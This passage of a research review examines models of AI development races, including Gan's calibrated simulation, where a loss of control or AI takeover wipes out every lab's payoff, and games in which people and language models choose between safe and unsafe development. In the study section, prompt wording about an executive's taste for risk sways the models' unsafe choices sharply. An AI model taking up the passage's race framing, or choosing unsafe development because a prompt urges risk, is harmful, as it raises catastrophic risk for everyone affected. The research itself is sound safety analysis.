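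Han and colleagues partly address the second objection. In their supplementary material, an unsafe developer's setback also takes some or all of its safe opponent's earnings, and the boundaries for short races don't move. But the way they model the harm almost guarantees this result. In a short race, a safe developer that faces an unsafe one has hardly any earnings, and a setback can't take more than it has earned. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, a failure takes the same amount from both players, however little they have gained.

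Researchers still use the evolutionary method, now often alongside experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes predictions from a later model by Domingos and Han, which adds a fourth strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. In that model, the most common strategy is to be always unsafe when the maximum setback risk is 10%, the new strategy when it is 60%, and conditional safety when it is 90%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* fits a similar model to people's choices, and the fitted model reproduces the fall in unsafe behaviour at the highest risk.

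### How much a sweep can show

A sweep is a good way to expose results that depend on one particular choice of numbers and to find unexpected patterns, such as the Goldilocks effect. It can't show that the model resembles the world, and how convincing it is depends on choices the researchers made before running it.

One of those choices is which equilibrium to report. Stafford and colleagues consider only equilibria in which both players use the same strategy and never randomize, and they report only the safest of these. They note that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each player then holds back only if it expects the other to do so. Those are also the cases in which a treaty or a reassuring signal might change behaviour, so it would help to see both extremes on the same chart. Leaving out equilibria in which the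 players use different strategies may matter too, because these were common in the game studied by Iskhakov and colleagues.

A sweep over parameter values doesn't vary the rules of the game, which are also a modeling choice. With α at 0.9 and κ at 4, the cheaper pact described earlier has no upper limit on the gap, and no change in κ removes the limit for the original pact. In the pricing game of Iskhakov and colleagues, having the firms take turns instead of moving simultaneously can reduce the number of equilibria from hundreds of millions to one, if the technology is certain to improve in every period. Doraszelski avoided part of this problem by also changing the shape of the link between knowledge and success, which is how he found that the follower doesn't always work harder than the leader.

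Comparing several models doesn't test an assumption they all share. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that evolutionary models of AI development largely concentrate on winner-takes-all arms races. It adds that companies might instead share safety tests, or agree to share exceptionally large profits. If every model starts by assuming a race, their agreement is poor evidence that a race will happen.

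The size of a region on a map depends on which values the map includes, so it is not a probability. In nine of the map's 15 cells, or 60%, a pact works for some gap. Adding two rows with α at 1.8 and 2.1, where the pact never works, would reduce this to 43%. Judging how likely a pact is to work requires evidence about which values are realistic and how they are related. For example, a technology with very valuable early discoveries may also have a more valuable final prize. Gan's calibrated model of AI companies starts from estimates of such values and then varies them.

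## A calibrated simulation of competing AI labs

Calibrating a model means choosing its parameters to reproduce a few target numbers, so that its results can be expressed in months and percentages. Gan calibrates the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where labs accept a delay only if it removes enough danger to clear the racing hurdle. The simulation covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can fully automate coding to when it surpasses human experts in every field. The disaster in this model is a loss of control over AI or a similar catastrophic failure, and it wipes out every lab's payoff.

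### Two stocks and two dangers

Each lab builds up capability, $F$, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It grows according to

$$\dot F=\phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon},$$

where $K$ is the lab's computing power, usually called compute, and $x$ is the share of it that goes to capability research. Compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. With $\varepsilon$ at one half, four times as much research compute only doubles the speed. The factor $\phi(F)$ rises tenfold over the period because better AI helps with the research. A lab that spends half of its compute on capability research needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and three months for the second.

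The other stock is safety knowledge, $S$, which grows according to

$$\dot S=\sigma\,y(s).$$

Here $s$ is the share of compute used for safety research, and $\sigma$ is what a month of safety research adds when that share is 5%. The factor $y(s)$ is 1 at a share of 5% and 1.5 at 20%. Returns diminish this way because half of the learning at 5% needs no dedicated compute. For example, a lab can learn by studying systems already in use.

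Capability and safety knowledge together determine the hazard rate:

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

The term $h(F)$ is the danger per month of having a system with capability $F$, and $k(F)\,\dot F$ is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. They correspond to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state risk and transition risk. During a pause, only the first remains, and it shrinks because safety research continues.

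Gan's calibration sets $\sigma$ at 0.086 per month. A year of safety research at the 5% share therefore adds about 1.03 to $S$, which multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by $e^{-1.03}$, or about 0.36. Safety research at this rate halves the hazard every eight months. In the baseline, this can continue indefinitely, and the knowledge never goes out of date.

When a lab spends half its compute on capability research, the equations give a hazard rate of about 0.5% a month at the start and 11% a month after 15 months. The chance that the disaster has happened by then is about 29%, and it rises to 75% over the last three months.

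### Judgments as targets

The main targets come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Its worked example has three companies, a full-speed takeoff of 18 months and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In the example, that chance falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These numbers are judgments rather than estimates from data. The group wrote that it gave them for the sake of example and that it was "highly uncertain" about how fast and how dangerous a takeoff would be.

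Gan also assumes that, at full speed, each lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Half of the assumed hazard comes from having the systems and half from advancing them, and three quarters of it falls in the upper half of the capability scale. Gan compares some of these choices with company accounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, which matches a doubling every six months, although Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs and spending is not the same as computing power. Outside estimates put research and development at about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and about 60% of Anthropic's.

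Gan sets each of the four remaining parameters to match a target. Gan chooses research productivity so that the full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and the size of the hazard so that this takeoff has a 75% chance of disaster. The value of $\sigma$ makes a 12-month pause at the start reduce that chance to 40%. The advantage of a head start in the contest for the prize is set so that three competing labs choose to spend 50% on capability research. The 18-month race and its 75% chance of disaster are therefore assumptions, from which the model calculates what would happen under other conditions.

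Calibration has two benefits over an ordinary parameter sweep. It shows how large an effect is, and when Gan changes one assumption and refits the rest, the versions being compared still describe the same starting race. But four free parameters can usually match four targets even if the equations are wrong. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the equations, and Gan says that matching a target doesn't validate the assumed hazard.

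How Gan's model fits the 40% target depends heavily on when the pause happens. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research, and it didn't have an early pause in mind. In Gan's equations an early pause is much better, because little danger builds up while the lab waits and the knowledge it gains makes everything that follows safer. A year's pause halfway up the capability scale, calculated by the same method Gan uses for the target, would reduce the chance of disaster only from 75% to about 67%. Safety research would have to be about four times as productive as Gan assumes for that later pause to reduce the chance to 40%.

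### The race and the common rule

Under a common rule, all labs use the same research share, chosen to maximize their joint payoff. Gan compares this with races between different numbers of labs:

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
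| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

By month 69 compute has grown about 2,900-fold, so a research share of 0.06% is still more than three times the compute a racing lab used for research in its first month. Safety knowledge has reached 5.9, compared with 1.6 at the end of the 18-month race. It therefore cuts the hazard at the end to about 0.3% of its unprotected level, compared with 21% in the race.

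This requires compute and safety knowledge to grow at the same rates for almost six years. Labs that did hardly any research might well buy less compute, and safety researchers might run out of easy discoveries. Every serious competitor would also have to follow the rule. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The last row of the table allows for such a limit. If one accepts the other inputs, its 47% is probably a better guide than the 6% to what an American rule could achieve on its own.

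In Gan's baseline, the danger rises with the number of labs because the racing hurdle is higher when there are more of them. An extra lab does not add hazard by itself, since the baseline splits a given amount of hazard among the labs. In another version, each lab brings its own fixed amount of hazard. Labs may then do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still increases in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

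The four-lab result is probably exaggerated. The labs put 95% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves none for serving customers. They can do this because revenue during the takeoff doesn't count towards their payoffs. Real labs have bills and investors, which limits how much compute they can divert from customers.

Changing how much a head start matters has as large an effect as changing the number of labs. If a month's lead improved the odds of winning half as much, three labs would spend 8% of their compute on capability research and the chance of disaster would be 49%. If it improved the odds twice as much, they would spend up to the 95% limit. Gan has no direct evidence for this parameter.

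### Safety research during a race

Suppose every lab has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. Safety knowledge then grows 1.6 times as fast. If the labs kept capability research at 50%, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 46%. But with less danger left to remove, the labs gain less from waiting another month, so they raise capability research to 75%, again leaving nothing for customers. The chance of disaster then falls only to 53.6%.

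The extra speed thus cancels about a quarter of the benefit, a milder case of the risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Most of the remaining danger existed before the labs sped up. Under a common rule, the same 25% safety share gives a 4.1% chance of disaster.

Safety research and a limit on speed work much better together. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require labs to spend at least 25% of their compute on safety and at least 70% on customers, leaving 5% for capability research. Under the rules of Gan's model, the takeoff would then last about 33 months, with a 12% chance of disaster. The group expects the safety work to also advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would. The takeoff would then last about 28 months, with about a 19% chance of disaster. That is still far below the 53.6% from the safety requirement alone, with a delay of less than a year.

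### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

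Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race in the model, because each lab can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from being early. Turning the accord's commitments into law would make them binding but wouldn't change that incentive. The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more or better safety research. Gan uses the 53.6% figure to show how limited that reduction would be even with a safety share of 25%, and the accord doesn't require any particular share.

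A voluntary promise to go slower wouldn't do much better unless everyone kept it. If one lab cut its research to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, because each would already be more likely to win with one competitor almost out of the contest, and a further head start would be worth slightly less. The chance of disaster would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved by a rule that binds all three labs.

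This reading follows almost directly from what the model includes. In the model, labs can't withdraw a system they find to be dangerous during an audit, and a board can't stop a training run. If the accord led to decisions like these, it could slow development without mentioning speed. Gan cites a hint of this in the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, where Anthropic says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. But a lab can continue its research while it delays a release, and Gan's race is about research.

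Auditors might also make a later agreement on speed easier to enforce, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace themselves only if they can see what their rivals are doing. The accord doesn't currently require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals would learn little from them.

### Starting from a lower risk

Many people would consider a 75% chance of disaster far too high, so Gan repeats the calculation with 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan refits the contest so that three labs still race for 18 months. The common rule now reduces the chance of disaster from 25% to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

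The lower starting risk also changes how much each cause of racing matters. Gan removes the two causes, the contest for the prize and each lab's neglect of the hazard it imposes on the others, one at a time. The figures for 25% in the middle two rows follow from Gan's percentages:

| | Starting risk of 75% | Starting risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Race with both causes | 75% | 25% |
| No contest for the prize | 12% | about 10% |
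| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 33% | about 8% |
| Neither cause (common rule) | 6% | 4% |

With a starting risk of 75%, removing the contest first achieves 91% of the possible improvement. Removing it once each lab already counts all the hazard it adds achieves the remaining 39%. The average of the two is 65%. With a starting risk of 25%, the three figures are 69%, 20% and 44%.

The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times as strong a reason to slow down, and this applies to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning the prize. So there is no single correct percentage of the danger to attribute to the contest for the prize. The claim that the contest explains over 90% depends on both the high starting risk and the choice to remove the contest first.

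### When the calibration fails

If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and gives a 4% chance of disaster, so the main result hardly changes. Short takeoffs are harder to fit, and below about 13 months no value for the advantage of a head start makes three labs settle on a research share of 50%.

A short takeoff concentrates the same total danger into fewer months, so finishing early avoids more of the danger from half-understood systems and waiting becomes less attractive. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50% on research does better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can. But the race doesn't go away. If Gan keeps the original advantage of a head start instead of refitting it, the labs go straight to the 95% limit, finish in seven months and have a 77% chance of disaster.

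This failure matters because the calibration's main source, the AI Futures Project, forecasts takeoffs this short. Gan reports that the project's median forecasts for the length of this period range from nine to 18 months, and the calibration breaks down in part of that range.

It also fails if the full-speed chance of disaster is below about 12%, because the danger is then so small that labs would spend more than 50% on research even without a prize to compete for. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though Gan points out that the chance should be higher given a fast takeoff. It fails too if the year's pause at the start leaves the chance of disaster above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having systems rather than from advancing them.

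The productivity of safety research, $\sigma$, affects the race in a less obvious way. Gan changes it while keeping the other parameters as they are:

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of disaster if labs stay at 50% research | Research share labs choose | Chance of disaster in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times baseline | 63% | 61% | 66% |
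| 1.5 times baseline | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times baseline | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Labs speed up when safety research becomes less productive, because they learn too little from another month of waiting to justify the delay. They also speed up when it becomes more productive, because less danger remains for another month to remove. At half the baseline productivity, Gan found no equilibrium in which all the labs choose the same share. If labs learned nothing from safety research, even a common rule wouldn't slow them down, since waiting would only expose them to danger for longer.

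The result that a common rule would reduce the danger is fairly robust as long as safety research works reasonably well, but the exact size of the reduction and the 50% research share are not. Properly testing these results would require measurements of how much particular safety work lowers the risk, which nobody has for disasters of this kind.

### Choosing a rule without knowing how safety research works

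A regulator may have to act before such measurements exist. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks how much would be lost by acting without them. The model has the same two stocks but only one lab, and the regulator sets the fixed shares of the lab's compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during a full-speed takeoff, and no capability level may arrive more than 12 months late.

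The regulator doesn't know which of 13 possible safety technologies is the real one. They differ in how productive safety research is, whether its findings still work on stronger systems, whether it benefits from growing compute, whether it also speeds up capability, and whether danger continues after the takeoff. For each technology, Gan calculates a rule's regret, which is how much higher the chance of disaster is under that rule than under the best fixed shares for that technology. The regulator picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest.

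In the main case, where customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end of the takeoff, this rule gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. Its results for some of the technologies are:

| Safety technology | Chance of disaster at full speed | Chance under the fixed rule | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% | 0 |
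| 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% | 0 |
| Findings partly fail on stronger systems | 87% | 77% | 0 |
| Safety work also speeds up capability | 75% | 59% | 5.4 |

In the ten technologies where safety work doesn't advance capability, the regulator loses surprisingly little by not knowing which technology it faces. It knows in advance how much service customers will lose under each rule and how much delay the rule will cause, and the ranking of the rules within its budget hardly changes from one technology to another. Even with larger budgets for lost services, regret in these ten cases never exceeds 0.28 points. When Gan also varies other parts of the calibration, regret reaches 1.13 points at most.

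The regulator's regret is larger if safety work speeds up capability, because better AI then arrives sooner and customers lose less than the regulator expected. A regulator who had known this could have spent more on safety for the same loss to customers. In the main case, finding out whether safety work speeds up capability would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it at all.

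A rule can have low regret and still be dangerous. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the fixed rule has no regret but leaves a 97% chance of disaster, because no other feasible rule would do better. Information about productivity has no value in this exercise partly because the regulator has to complete the takeoff with at most a year's delay. The information would be valuable to a regulator who could stop the takeoff on learning that the chance of disaster was 97%.

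## Experiments with human and AI players

Gan's model assumes that labs know exactly what another month of delay is worth to them. Experiments can show whether and how people behave differently when they have to judge this for themselves.

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which advanced them 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

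Each round, players also got 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Being unsafe therefore gave a player 1.4 more points than being safe, whatever the rival did.

At the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% risk. Losers faced no setback and kept their round payments.

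The formulas in the paper give these average earnings for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Each, if both are always safe | Always unsafe, against always safe | Each, if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 |

At the two higher risks, both players do much better if both are safe. But against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Even careful players therefore have a reason to be unsafe occasionally, so the rate of unsafe choices doesn't measure only recklessness.

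### What people did

From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 56% when it was 60%, and 56% when it was 90%. Unsafe play was therefore most common where it was least dangerous. (One figure caption in the paper says the opposite, but the reported averages and test results agree with each other.)

Domingos and Han compared each participant's average over all rounds, with 98, 105 and 138 people in the three groups. The 10% group differed significantly from the 60% group (t = 2.64, p = 0.027) and the 90% group (t = 2.81, p = 0.016), while the 60% and 90% groups barely differed from each other (t = −0.01, p = 1). Of these comparisons, they had preregistered only the last, expecting people to play more safely when the risk was higher. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to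 predict unsafe play, but found no link.

The difference between the 10% group and the others is less certain than the p-values suggest. Domingos and Han added that group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. About 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The tests also treat the two members of a pair as independent, although each reacts to the other. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that allow for this and control for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude.

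Domingos and Han attribute the high rate of unsafe play to the race itself. The best evidence for this is how people responded to their rivals. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had played unsafe as when the rival had played safe (p = 0.002).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% (p = 0.048). This effect isn't significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.11). When the player's own last choice was unsafe, each step of lead instead raised the estimated odds by about a fifth. This was common, since more than half of all choices were unsafe. The analyses were also exploratory, which makes a result just below the 5% threshold easy to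 get by chance.

The result resembles the prediction in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a hostile laggard may gamble, but the experiment's rules could produce it without any fear of losing. A player too far behind to catch up gets 1.4 more from every unsafe choice and runs no risk, because only winners suffer setbacks. When the maximum risk is 60%, a leader who is sure to win loses about 7 points on average with each unsafe choice. The laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* faces a much worse gamble, because its deployment can cause a disaster that hurts both sides and is worse for it than losing.

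People also responded to risk far less sharply than predicted by the evolutionary model that Domingos and Han use to interpret their results. With strong imitation of successful players, the model predicts unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels. Its predictions come close to the human figures only when imitation is so weak that a player has just a 62% chance of copying someone who earned 50 points more.

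### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 study by Pham and colleagues, has language models play the same game against copies of themselves. A program hides each choice until both players have made theirs, then calculates progress and payments. The study compares seven models with the people in the earlier experiment. For five of the models, it reports these rates of unsafe choices:

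| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which chose unsafe development in 33% and 22% of the first five rounds. Opus almost always chose it at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Each figure for a model in the table comes from only ten races, so small differences mean little, but the models clearly don't all play the same way.

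GPT-5.4 nano has nearly the same average as people, but different factors predict its choices. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice. The rival's last choice accounted for 48% of the weight in the predictions for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. For GPT-5 nano, the gap between the players was the most important factor.

People also varied much more than the AI models. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven typical patterns. People appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. A simulation that used one of these models in place of people could match their average behavior but miss most of the ways they play.

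In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the AI models' unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). If a company used AI agents to make such decisions, a line in the prompt might therefore affect their behaviour more than the actual risks would.

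It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't among the seven. Qwen answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a round, and 17% of those about expected payoffs. In another test, they presented the game through several different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story affected Qwen's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did. The rules were identical, so at least some of its behaviour was a response to wording.

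### More than two players

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, using GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano. Steps, setbacks and the prize work as before, but the round payments depend on how many companies are safe. If $k$ of $N$ companies are safe, each safe company gets

$$\frac{4}{k+1.5(N-k)}-1,$$

and each unsafe company gets 1.5 times the fraction, without subtracting 1. With four companies, two of them safe, the safe ones lose 0.2 points in that round and the unsafe ones gain 1.2.

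Pooling these races gives the following rates of unsafe choices by position:

| Model and prompt | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, no description of the executive | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5 nano, risk-seeking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, no description of the executive | 84% | 85% | 86% |

The first row looks like a laggard effect, and the second looks like the reverse. Pham and colleagues suggest that the reversal arises because unsafe companies move faster, so companies already inclined to be unsafe are more likely to lead. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners chose the unsafe option 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experiment can separate the effect of being ahead from this selection effect only if it assigns the lead at random.

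Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5 nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payments per round also change with the number of companies, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of competition.

### Laggards who don't give up

Older experiments on patent races don't include accidents, but they test whether laggards drop out. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested the model of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader invests more than the follower. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race didn't come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened.

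*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment in which 94 people took part in 470 races to raise their knowledge stock to 16 units and win a prize of 20. In each round, a player could add no units, one unit at a cost of 0.2, or two units at a cost of 0.8. If both players did research, each gained an extra unit as a spillover. Progress did not depend on luck, so theory predicts that a player two or more units behind quits at once and the leader continues at low effort.

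On the scale from 0 to 2, average effort was about 1.7 for tied players, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for laggards. Theory predicts this order, but many laggards kept spending even though players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. The average for laggards includes some who were only one unit behind and had a real chance of winning. Still, both experiments suggest that people give up less readily than the models assume. If states behave the same way, Stafford and Trager's model may overstate how often a large gap ends a race without an agreement. However, people who come to a laboratory to play a game may just be reluctant to do nothing, and the sums of money were small.

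Effort was also about 0.8 higher in rounds that followed a spillover. Kassab and Xie interpret this as an incentive effect, in line with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that firms do research partly to learn from others. But a spillover happened only if both players had just invested, so effort may have been higher partly because active players stay active. Comparing races with and without spillovers would settle this, but all of their races had them.

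An experiment by Silipo (2005), which Kassab and Xie summarize, let players choose whether to cooperate on research. Players who started in equal positions were more likely to cooperate than those who didn't, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This fits Erkal and Minehart's prediction that firms share less as a project nears completion.

### Races between role-playing teams

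*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies, compete to build very advanced AI. Each turn, a team divides its research effort and takes up to two other actions of almost any kind, which it may keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

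In the game, unlike in the laboratory races, a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everybody. Several teams often complete their final systems on the last turn, and each team then rolls separately for safety. If three systems each had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three were safe would be 51%.

No team delayed deploying its final system over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it themselves until the end. Some games went better because the players paused development earlier, before the most advanced systems were within reach. Delaying on the last turn is different because the team may have no later turn in which to benefit.

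In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. A laggard can therefore be dangerous even without a risky technology of its own, but Stafford and Trager's model doesn't let it attack. A leader that expected an attack would have a further reason to share its gains, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see agreements that guarantee rival states' autonomy as critical. But the few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were fragile, and usually at least one team with a large research capacity broke them.

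When teams published all their research, the companies almost always raced, whereas Gan's model predicts that full publication removes the incentive to race. In the game, a published breakthrough could bring several companies within reach of the final system at once, and each still wanted to meet its own conditions for victory. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare these games with similar ones in which research stayed secret, so publication may not have caused the racing.

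The three facilitators designed the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and wrote the paper with a fourth researcher who led their discussions. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Because they built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act, the racing is weak evidence. The attacks and broken agreements are more informative because the players chose them, although most players were already interested in AI and its risks.

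### Testing shared harm and spillovers

None of these experiments varies who suffers from an accident or how much rivals learn from each other. A few changes to Domingos and Han's game would make that possible.

Suppose that, instead of the winner's setback, every unsafe choice has a 10% chance of causing a failure that destroys 20 points. In some pairs, the player who caused the failure loses all 20 points, and in others each player loses 10. Both players start with enough points to cover their losses. An unsafe choice destroys 2 points on average but adds only 1 to the pair's combined round payments, so the pair is worse off under either rule. The player who makes that choice gains 1.4 points in round payments and expects to lose 2 if it bears the harm alone, or 1 if the harm is shared. Leaving the prize aside, a selfish player should choose the safe option in the first case and the unsafe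 option in the second. If people are equally careful in both cases, models of shared harm overstate the problem.

The computer could simulate spillovers by passing on none, half or all of each player's steps to the other. The prize rule would also have to change, because any lead currently wins and halving every lead would leave the winner the same. A lottery in which a bigger lead gives a better chance of winning would solve this. If both players start level and all steps spill over, neither can get ahead, and Gan's reasoning implies that the prize should no longer give them a reason to be unsafe.

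Some pairs should start level, while in others a randomly chosen player should start two steps ahead. Any first-round difference between leaders and laggards would then be caused by their position rather than by earlier choices. Another version could test the technology-sharing pact by letting the laggard stop research in exchange for steps from the leader.

Such an experiment would need more people than the original. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the 10% and 60% groups, it would need about 135 players per group, and up to twice as many because partners influence each other. Small teams that have to agree on each choice would also represent a company or a government better than one person playing for a few pounds.

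## What history and the AI industry show

Governments and companies have raced for much higher stakes than the prizes in laboratory experiments, but nobody can rerun those races with one rule changed. Stafford and Trager support their technology-sharing pact with one historical case, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The evidence on AI is newer and consists mostly of incident reports and tests of AI models.

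### Civilian technology in return for restraint

The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and more than 50 other countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. Article IV committed all members to help spread peaceful nuclear technology.

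Stafford and Trager's best evidence for calling this a bargain is the order of events. By the end of 1966, the two superpowers had agreed to ban the transfer of weapons technology to new states. Countries without weapons objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. A 1958 American intelligence estimate had judged some of these countries capable of building a bomb within ten years. The superpowers began to revise the draft in 1967 and added the promises about peaceful technology. The UN General Assembly then approved the revised draft in June 1968.

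Civilian nuclear technology resembles the ordinary discoveries in the model. It helps a state build weapons, its accidents cross borders, and much of it is secret, so one state can be ahead of another. Stafford and Trager also see the Goldilocks effect in the negotiations. In their account, the nuclear powers made concessions because several states were close to a bomb, and most of the others signed because they were not too close. This is plausible, but unless someone measured the gaps independently, "close enough" and "not too close" could describe the parties to almost any treaty.

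Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the treaty involved many more states than their model does, and that nuclear weapons already existed. They handle the second difference with a simpler version of the model in which the leader reaches TAI immediately.

The weapons already existed, which seems a more serious difference than they suggest. In their pact, a leader that finds TAI makes no concessions. The nuclear powers had already won their race, but they made concessions because they feared that others would get the bomb too. In the model, a second player can't get TAI because only one player wins. Spaniel's butter-for-bombs bargain, in which a state wins concessions because it could become powerful, fits the nuclear case more closely.

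The location of the prize also matters, because a constant gap protects the leader only if the dangerous step is still ahead of everyone. TAI always lies beyond the highest level anyone has reached, so a laggard can't get there with old discoveries. The bomb, however, lay at a known level that the leaders had passed. Suppose a bomb takes ten discoveries, and the leader has 15 and the laggard seven. If the leader shares one old discovery for each new one it makes, the gap stays at eight, but the laggard can build a bomb after three transfers.

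### What the treaty was for

The political scientist Dane Swango rejects the idea that the treaty traded technology for restraint. Gheorghe summarizes his argument in a review forum, Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8*. Swango argues that Article IV was not much of a concession by the United States, which continued its earlier policy of helping other countries when that suited its wider interests and was also willing to help some states that stayed outside the treaty.

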